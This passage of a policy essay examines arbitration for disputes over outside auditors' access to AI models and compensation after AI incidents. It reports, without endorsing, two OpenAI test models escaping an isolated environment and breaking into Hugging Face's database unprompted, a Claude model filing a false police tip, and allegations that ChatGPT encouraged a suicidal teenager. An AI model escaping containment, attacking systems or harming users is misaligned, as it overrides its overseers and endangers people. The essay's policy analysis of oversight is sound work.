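| Cost | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks |

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so one party's own board would settle the dispute.

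Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for a four-month pilot. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether models can act against users. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge but is still welcome, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

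### Who has a legal right to look

The legal right to demand access to AI models belongs mostly to regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. It can ask for access through an interface or to the source code, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, but an organisation like METR has no right to access without such an appointment. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, expects them to bring in independent evaluators, whom they choose themselves, for models that pose systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company means to meet this code and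 California's law.

The EU's Digital Services Act does give researchers a way to obtain data, though from very large online platforms and search engines. A chatbot comes under it only if the Commission designates it as one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, able to protect the data and willing to publish their results free of charge.
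2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, decides whether to send the platform a formal request.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.
4. The regulator decides on the objection within another 15 days.
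5. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation with the regulator. The mediator cannot impose terms.

This route opened only in October 2025, and the best-known refusals concern a simpler duty in the same law, which requires platforms to let researchers use data that is already public. The Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had breached that duty, and in December 2025 it fined X €120m, partly for obstructing researchers. The procedure for vetted researchers works much like a regulator's order to which the platform can object. Researchers don't have to bargain with the platform, and the platform can't refuse just because a request is inconvenient.

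American state laws are weaker on access. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, including how they use outside evaluators, and to report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't give evaluators the right to see anything. It protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but not those who report them to a private evaluator such as METR. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published plans and incident reports.

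A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the draft a variation on another bill, the Frontier Act, and doubts that it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

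Nobody appears to have proposed compulsory arbitration, whether conventional or final-offer, for disputes over auditors' access. The nearest equivalents are the mediation stage in the Digital Services Act and OpenAI's internal appeals.

### Two packages

Suppose a law did let an approved auditor call in a final-offer arbitrator. The developer offers a quick look at the released model with almost complete freedom to publish. The auditor wants to see much more and would accept limits on what it can publish. The arbitrator scores how far each offer is from the term they would have set, from 0 (identical) to 10:

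| Issue | Developer's offer | Auditor's offer | Developer's distance | Auditor's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | The model's answers and raw reasoning | Training records and monitoring logs as well | 6 | 3 |
| Model versions | The released model | The strongest internal model as well | 5 | 1 |
| Time | 4 weeks | 16 weeks | 2 | 4 |
| Publication | Anything, after 30 days' notice | The developer can cut secrets, and a neutral person checks the cuts | 1 | 3 |
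| Total | | | 14 | 11 |

If the arbitrator has to choose a whole package, the auditor wins with a total distance of 11, against 14 for the developer. If the arbitrator decides issue by issue, the auditor wins on depth and model versions and the developer wins on time and publication. The total distance is then 7, which looks better than either package.

This combination of terms would be bad, though. The auditor would have four weeks to read the logs instead of the sixteen it wanted, and could then publish what it found, including how to get past the developer's monitors. The developer offered unrestricted publication only because a released model's answers contain few secrets. If the arbitrator adds 3 points for the lack of time and 8 for the leak, the total is 18, worse than either side's package. Using the auditor's publication term instead lowers the total to 12, which is still no better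 than the auditor's full package.

Issue-by-issue selection would also change the offers. If the arbitrator might combine a developer's publication term with the auditor's access term, the developer would stop offering unrestricted publication. Both sides would have to make each term acceptable alongside any term the other might propose, and they could no longer trade less access for more freedom to publish.

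When an arbitrator must choose between whole packages, a bad demand can succeed if the rest of the package is good enough. Suppose the auditor also asks to keep a copy of the model's weights on its own servers, and the arbitrator thinks this worsens the score of its depth term from 3 to 5. The auditor's package still wins, with a total of 13 against 14, so the auditor gets the copy.

The cost of the audit is the easiest issue to separate, because the terms on depth of access, model versions, time and publication work the same way whoever pays for the computing. Those four terms should stay together.

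### Whose interests the arbitrator hears

Because the public is not a party to the dispute, an arbitrator could overlook most of the benefit of an audit. Suppose another month of testing would cost the developer $4m in delayed sales, and would be worth $1m to the auditor and $30m to everyone else. An arbitrator who considered only the two parties would refuse the extra month.

New Jersey told arbitrators in police pay disputes to consider the public's interest, and a law on audits could do the same. But somebody would have to present evidence of that interest. Auditors say they act for the public, but they also want to publish findings and be invited back. The public also includes customers who would benefit from an earlier release. A regulator could represent these interests by filing a third package of terms alongside the auditor's and the developer's, like the neutral proposal in Iowa.

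The public may also care about different terms from the auditor. An auditor may be content to see everything and publish little, but outsiders would then have to take its word. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and argues that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they can't inspect. An arbitrator who agreed would give publication more weight than the auditor does in the example.

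### Settling too comfortably

An agreement between an auditor and a developer may come at the public's expense. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company and too small to check it, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

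METR and Apollo have acted like independent auditors in public. METR has twice criticised Anthropic's evidence as inadequate, and Apollo complained about its access while its pilot was still running. However, METR agreed both times that the risk was low, and readers can't fully check that conclusion.

Access may affect evaluators' independence more than money does. Transluce takes no fee, and Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. METR says that developers have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for research and engineering. An evaluator that takes no cash still needs developers to give it access again, and there are only a few leading developers.

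Compulsory arbitration would not reduce auditors' dependence on developers if only the two parties could start it. An auditor that took one developer to arbitration might find others less willing to work with it, so it would probably accept poor terms instead. The resulting low dispute rate would look like success. Letting a regulator start a case, or setting minimum terms that an auditor cannot waive, would help. Assigning auditors from an approved list would also make each one less dependent on any one developer.

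Publishing the terms of an auditor's access also helps and doesn't require an arbitrator. Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI declined and how that affected Transluce's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot.

### What only the developer knows

A developer knows which models it has, what records it keeps and which tests went badly, but an auditor has to make its requests without knowing what exists. The auditor is therefore in the position of the less-informed side in the Alabama experiment. If it leaves the monitoring logs out of its final offer because it doesn't know about them, the arbitrator cannot add them.

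The developer's own knowledge is also incomplete, as we see from the transcripts that Anthropic missed. A law could therefore require the developer to give the auditor, in confidence, an inventory of its models, logs and safety tests before either side makes an offer. Compiling the inventory might uncover problems the developer had not noticed.

Redactions are harder, because the developer knows best whether a sentence reveals a trade secret or is merely embarrassing. Apollo's agreement does not let OpenAI ask for a cut only because a finding is unfavourable, but OpenAI could still describe such a finding as confidential. A neutral expert who read the full text could check each cut. An arbitrator would be well suited to this, since each check would concern a specific passage and would not take long.

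### Mistakes that money cannot repair

A refund can correct a licence fee that an arbitrator set $5m too high, but nobody can take back stolen weights or a published method for evading a developer's safeguards. If, for example, putting a copy of the weights on the auditor's servers adds a 1-in-200 chance of theft, and a theft would do $10bn of harm, the expected cost is $50m. If the theft happened, a nonprofit auditor could pay only a tiny part of the damage.

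Refusing access can also do permanent harm, if an auditor would have found a dangerous fault before release, so it isn't safe for the arbitrator to always choose the developer's offer. Access on the developer's premises and machines is usually better, and both companies' new arrangements work this way. But if the auditor's package includes a copy of the weights and the developer's package allows only a chat window, a final-offer arbitrator cannot order on-site access. A law that used final offers would at least have to list terms that no offer may contain, such as moving the weights of an unreleased model to another organisation.

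### A regulator's order or an expert panel

A regulator has a duty to the public and can act even if the auditor and developer are both satisfied. It can also apply the same terms to every developer, so that no company loses months to an audit that its competitors avoid. The EU already has these powers. But the AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market, so the Commission may have difficulty reaching a model used only inside the company, the kind OpenAI has let Apollo and Transluce test. A regulator also needs experts who could earn far more at the companies they inspect, and foreign governments may press it to be lenient with their firms, as the US government has pressed Australia and Canada over payments for news.

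A conventional panel could handle the details better than one that must choose between two packages. A panel with a chair, an evaluation specialist and a security specialist could order two weeks of access to the released model, then open the logs if the first tests gave reason to, and end access if the auditor's security proved weak. A panel limited to two packages could do none of this. A conventional panel would also have to decide what the audit needs, because there is no obvious midpoint between a chat window and the source code. This weakens the usual objection that the parties would exaggerate their demands, expecting the panel to split the difference.

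The panel's weak point is its membership. Few people understand these models well enough, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or an evaluator, so Gyges's complaint about METR could also apply to the panel. Both sides could strike names from a list, as in New Jersey, and members could declare their ties in advance. But if only the parties could call the panel, it would not solve the problem of comfortable settlements.

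The regulator could therefore set the minimum terms and decide which models need an audit. The panel would settle disputes over scope and redactions within a few weeks. An arbitrator could still choose between the two sides' final offers to decide who pays for computing. If the developer offers to cover $200,000 and the auditor asks for $600,000, the wrong choice costs one of them at most $400,000, and a later payment can correct the error.

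## Compensation after AI incidents

An arbitrator who picks one of two figures seems well suited to setting compensation, because a later payment can correct a wrong award. Somebody must first decide whether the developer owes anything, and the difficulty of that decision varies greatly across three incidents from 2026.

### Three incidents

In July 2026 two OpenAI models being tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from an isolated environment and got into Hugging Face's production database, according to City & State PA (2026). OpenAI itself announced the break-in, so the facts are largely agreed. Hugging Face could claim the cost of its investigation and repairs and any business it lost, and its customers could claim if the break-in exposed their data.

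The legal basis for a claim is less clear. The main American law against hacking lets victims sue, but it covers intentional access, and OpenAI's models seem to have attacked Hugging Face without being told to. To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and caused its loss by taking too few precautions. California's courts often reject such claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial.

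*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" for developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta is asking a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. The state says the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A private arbitration award between OpenAI and Hugging Face would not bind the state.

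The false tip in Philadelphia did very little harm. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

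Anthropic doesn't dispute what happened, but the city would struggle to show a loss. If an officer spent five hours on the matter at $80 an hour, the loss would be $400, less than the lowest fee for arbitrating a single American medical bill. American courts also often refuse to let cities recover the ordinary cost of public services from whoever made them necessary. The case would be very different if detectives had acted on the tip and arrested someone.

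The third incident is the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family is suing OpenAI in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says ChatGPT drew Mathias unprompted into philosophical conversations that presented life as suffering. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot did not end the conversation or alert anyone when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. His father gives a similar account in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

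The family's claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Under strict product liability, the family would have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In a negligence claim, the family would have to show that OpenAI owed Mathias a duty and broke it. Either way, the family would also face the courts' traditional reluctance to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide.

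| | Hugging Face | Philadelphia | The Habib family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could claim | The company, affected customers, the state | The city | The parents and the estate |
| Questions of right | Did OpenAI owe a duty? Were its precautions reasonable? | Can a city claim for staff time? | Is ChatGPT a product? Was it defective? Did it cause the death? |
| Questions of amount | Repairs, investigation, lost business | A few hours of work | The value of a lost relationship |
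| What the two sides mostly dispute | The legal basis | Very little | Nearly everything |

### When responsibility is settled

Suppose OpenAI accepted that it must pay Hugging Face's losses and the two companies disagreed only about the amount. The evidence would be consultants' invoices and engineers' hours. If both sides expected an award of about $3m, with a standard deviation of $0.4m, the formula from the licence dispute puts their final offers at about $2.5m and $3.5m. If the arbitrator chose the other side's offer, either company would be about $0.5m worse off than it expected, which both could easily afford. Each side would also have a reason to drop its weakest items before the hearing.

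Lost business is harder to measure, because a customer who left in August might have left anyway. If that uncertainty raised the standard deviation to $2m, the offers would be about $0.5m and $5.5m. The companies would do better to agree on the invoices and send only the claim for lost business to the arbitrator.

Final offers would work less well for the Habib family, even if OpenAI accepted responsibility. California law allows parents compensation for the loss of a child's love and companionship, and for any financial support the child would have given them, but not for their grief. No invoice shows the value of lost love and companionship, so an arbitrator would have to rely on jury verdicts, which vary enormously, and on settlements, most of which are private.

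### When fault or cause is contested

No one yet knows which issues will decide most of the chatbot cases. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the federal suit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her son's death, survived an early motion to dismiss and then settled before the court reached the merits. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by another family, the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation by early 2026.

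Character.AI and OpenAI have disputed liability on several grounds. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes Character.AI's arguments that a chatbot's words are protected speech, that product liability law doesn't apply to a service, and that Garcia had not identified any legal duty. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

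In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator would have to choose one side's figure, even if the right amount lay between them. Suppose an arbitrator values a family's loss at $10m and finds that the chatbot was one of several causes, making the developer 30% responsible. A conventional arbitrator could award $3m. If the developer has offered nothing and the family has asked for $10m, a final-offer arbitrator who picks the figure closer to $3m would award nothing. The family would have won by asking for less than $6m, but it would have had to give up more than $4m of its claim without knowing that the arbitrator would settle on 30%.

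Moderate offers don't help either if some arbitrators blame the chatbot and would award $10m while others would award nothing, as in the licence dispute with two camps of arbitrators. A developer that offers $2m won't win over an arbitrator who blames the chatbot, and it will pay $2m to a family that another arbitrator would have awarded nothing.

An award that is only a figure also hides the arbitrator's reasons. An arbitrator might think that the safeguards were defective but did not cause the death. The developer should fix the defect and other families should hear of it, but an award of zero would not reveal it. A court or a conventional arbitrator should therefore decide responsibility first and give reasons, and leave only the amount to final-offer arbitration.

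### Compensation without proof of fault

Legislatures have sometimes required compensation without proof of fault. Britain's Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 made employers in dangerous industries, such as railways, mines and factories, pay for accidents at work whether or not anyone was to blame. If a worker died, the dependants got three years' wages, with a minimum of £150 and a maximum of £300. The family of a man who earned 30 shillings a week got £234. After two weeks off work, an injured worker got up to half pay, with a limit of £1 a week.

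The Act sent disputes to arbitration, including disputes over whether it applied at all. A joint committee of employers and workers, or an arbitrator both sides accepted, could decide them. Otherwise the county court judge acted as arbitrator. Because a formula fixed the amounts, there was little use for final offers.

Parliament hoped that Britain's Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 would provide a cheap and simple procedure. Workers no longer had to prove that their employer was at fault, but the Act covered only accidents "arising out of and in the course of the employment", and judges argued about those words for half a century. In 1904 the Court of Appeal had to decide whether they covered a bricklayer killed by lightning on a scaffold, and it held that they did because the height had increased the risk. A state insurance scheme replaced this system in 1948.

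The US vaccine injury programme deals with cause more directly. Congress created it in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A tax on vaccines pays for it, at 75 cents a dose for each disease prevented. Injured people claim against the government, not the manufacturer, and one of up to eight specialist judges, called special masters, decides the case. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must begin. Someone whose shoulder injury began within 48 hours of a flu vaccination, for example, does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, although the government can try to show another cause. People whose injuries are not in the table have to prove that the vaccine caused them.

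The programme covers medical costs and lost earnings. It also pays $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. Congress has not raised either amount since 1986, when $250,000 was worth roughly $750,000 in today's money. By 2025 people had filed about 29,000 claims, and the programme had paid more than $5bn on about 12,000 of them.

The US vaccine injury compensation programme is slow. The law gives a special master 240 days to decide a claim, but well over 1,000 new claims arrive in a typical year and cases often take several years. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government does not concede that the vaccine caused the injury, so the programme often pays without deciding whether the vaccine was the cause.

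Covid vaccines come under a separate emergency programme, in which officials decide claims and claimants can't go to a judge. By mid-2025 the programme had received about 14,000 claims over Covid products and paid only a few dozen. A fund that lets people claim without suing can still pay almost none of them.

### Proposals for an AI fund

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund for damage that insurance did not cover. In 2020 the lawyer Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Gábor Erdélyi proposed "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on financial regulation and at least partly financed by industry. These would pay claims that are very hard or impossible to win in court, such as those over harm nobody could have foreseen. No country appears to have created such a fund.

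The EU has chosen stricter liability instead. Its new product liability directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whereas the San Francisco families still face the question of whether AI is one. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. If a company withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court will presume the defect. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive.

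A no-fault fund would suit break-ins by AI agents better than deaths linked to chatbots. Investigators can usually tell from the logs which model entered which computer, so the cause is seldom in doubt, as with factory workers injured by machines. The fund could pay victims' invoices up to a limit and send disputes over lost business to final-offer arbitration. One break-in could lead to claims from thousands of customers, so the fund would need to allow group claims to avoid the bulk filing that overwhelmed the American medical-bill scheme.

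An equivalent of the vaccine table would be difficult to write for chatbot deaths. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. A table that presumed cause whenever someone had discussed suicide with a chatbot would cover many deaths to which the chatbot did not contribute, including the deaths of some people it had helped.

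The table could instead list failures that can be found in the logs, such as a chatbot encouraging a user who has announced a suicide plan, or breaking its developer's rule for such conversations. The fund would still pay some families whose child would have died anyway. The vaccine programme accepts such errors, and they may be worth accepting here to spare families a trial over their child's state of mind.

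### The lawyers' case for private arbitration

Some lawyers want more AI disputes to go to arbitration for the companies' sake. *The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026), an article from the American law firm Goodwin, warns that the other side in a lawsuit can demand a company's training data, model designs and algorithms. A court recently ordered OpenAI to hand over a training dataset despite its objections. Under the AI dispute rules of JAMS, a large private arbitration provider, qualified experts examine the systems in a secure environment, and levels of confidentiality are set from the start so the parties do not have to fight over each document.

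Goodwin also argues that such cases take months, while the average federal civil case takes nearly three years. But three years is closer to the usual wait for a trial, and most federal cases end well before trial. The court that ordered OpenAI to produce its dataset also required the other side to keep it under seal, so a lawsuit doesn't necessarily expose a company's secrets to competitors.

Still, expert inspection in a secure room is a good idea, and a victim might prefer it to years of argument over documents. A compulsory scheme could copy the inspection rules. But Goodwin's article advises companies on writing clauses into their contracts and does not consider what an injured person would lose.

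### What secrecy costs other victims

In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother said that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration under a contract her son had supposedly signed at 15, and that the contract capped the company's liability at $100. The company told Ars Technica (*After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*) that it had never offered her $100 or asserted that limit in her case. Her lawyer replied that the terms limited liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid. Outsiders can't easily check these accounts because the arbitration is private.

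MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025) reports that parents in another filing argued that an arbitration clause cannot bind children. They also argued that the defendants had left them "no practical choice" but to let an arbitrator decide whether it did. Secrecy can also affect a victim's own evidence. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that Megan Garcia, the plaintiff in the Character Technologies case, told senators that the company had called her son's conversations with its chatbot trade secrets. The company denies having refused her access to them.

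In court, evidence from one case can be used in others. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated 12 ChatGPT cases in February, and there are now 33, including the Habibs'. The plaintiffs' lawyers had argued that the cases involved the same defendants and the same product, and would require them to search terabytes of data. In separate private arbitrations, each family would have to obtain that data again, and arbitrators could reach opposite conclusions about the same version of ChatGPT without anyone noticing.

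Going to court does not guarantee openness. Garcia's case, for example, ended in a settlement. Coordinating cases can also delay individual families' claims. The February order halted all 12 cases until a judge took charge of them. The Raine family had opposed coordination, which OpenAI supported.

Private arbitration clauses often keep disputes secret, but a law that made arbitration compulsory could forbid this. The US vaccine injury programme publishes its special masters' decisions after giving the parties a chance to have medical details and trade secrets removed. An AI scheme could do the same and add a register of incidents, so that a family could see whether the safeguard that failed in its case had failed before.

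### Repeat players

A developer may defend dozens of claims and learn which arguments work and which arbitrators are sympathetic, while each family brings only one claim. The families risk being at the same disadvantage as the New Jersey employers who faced a union's expert without one of their own. If developers could also influence which arbitrators got work, arbitrators would have a reason to please them, as in the medical-bill scheme.

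A scheme could copy the vaccine programme, which pays its special masters a salary and reimburses claimants' reasonable legal costs even when they lose, as long as they had reasonable grounds and acted in good faith. This lets lawyers specialise in vaccine claims, so claimants too have people on their side who handle these cases regularly. But paying losing claimants' lawyers encourages weak claims, which may be part of why the programme is slow.

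### Juries and deterrence

A compulsory award would also take away the chance to put a case to a jury, which can award punitive damages as well as compensation. In 1917, the US Supreme Court upheld New York's workers' compensation law, partly because workers got a more certain payment in return for giving up the right to sue. An AI scheme that still made families prove fault and cause before an arbitrator would offer them much less in return.

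The scheme could let victims decide whether to accept an award. In Britain, a decision of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against banks and insurers, binds the company only if the customer accepts it. Someone who receives an American vaccine award can also reject it and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the vaccine law bars claims over a vaccine's design. The chatbot suits are largely about design, so a similar restriction in an AI law would make the right to reject an award almost worthless. Without that restriction, families with strong cases would reject their awards and sue, and developers would get little certainty in return for paying.

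A compensation fund's effect on deterrence depends on how much it pays for each injury and how it charges developers. Suppose a new safeguard would cost a developer $50m a year and prevent 20 serious injuries. If courts made the developer pay $10m for each injury, the safeguard would save it $200m. If a fund paid $250,000 for each injury and charged developers by market share, a developer with 40% of the market would save only $2m. American workers' compensation insurers make employers bear more of the cost of their own injuries by charging higher premiums to those with more claims. But even if the fund charged the developer the full $250,000 for each of its injuries, the safeguard would save it only $5m, far less than the safeguard's cost.

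However, lawsuits deter developers only if victims win them. If one victim in five got the $10m and the rest got nothing, the safeguard would save the developer $40m, which would still not justify its cost.

A fund could charge the developer more than it pays the victim. If it charged $3m an injury, the safeguard would save the developer $60m, and the difference between the charge and the payment could fund families' lawyers and incident investigations. State lawsuits could continue alongside the fund. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on a single day in October. In its nuisance suit, California seeks changes that damages would not bring about.

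None of this would have made much difference in Philadelphia, where the damages would be too small to change how any company tests its models. A fine for not reporting such an incident to a public body within a few days would probably do more than an arbitrator could.
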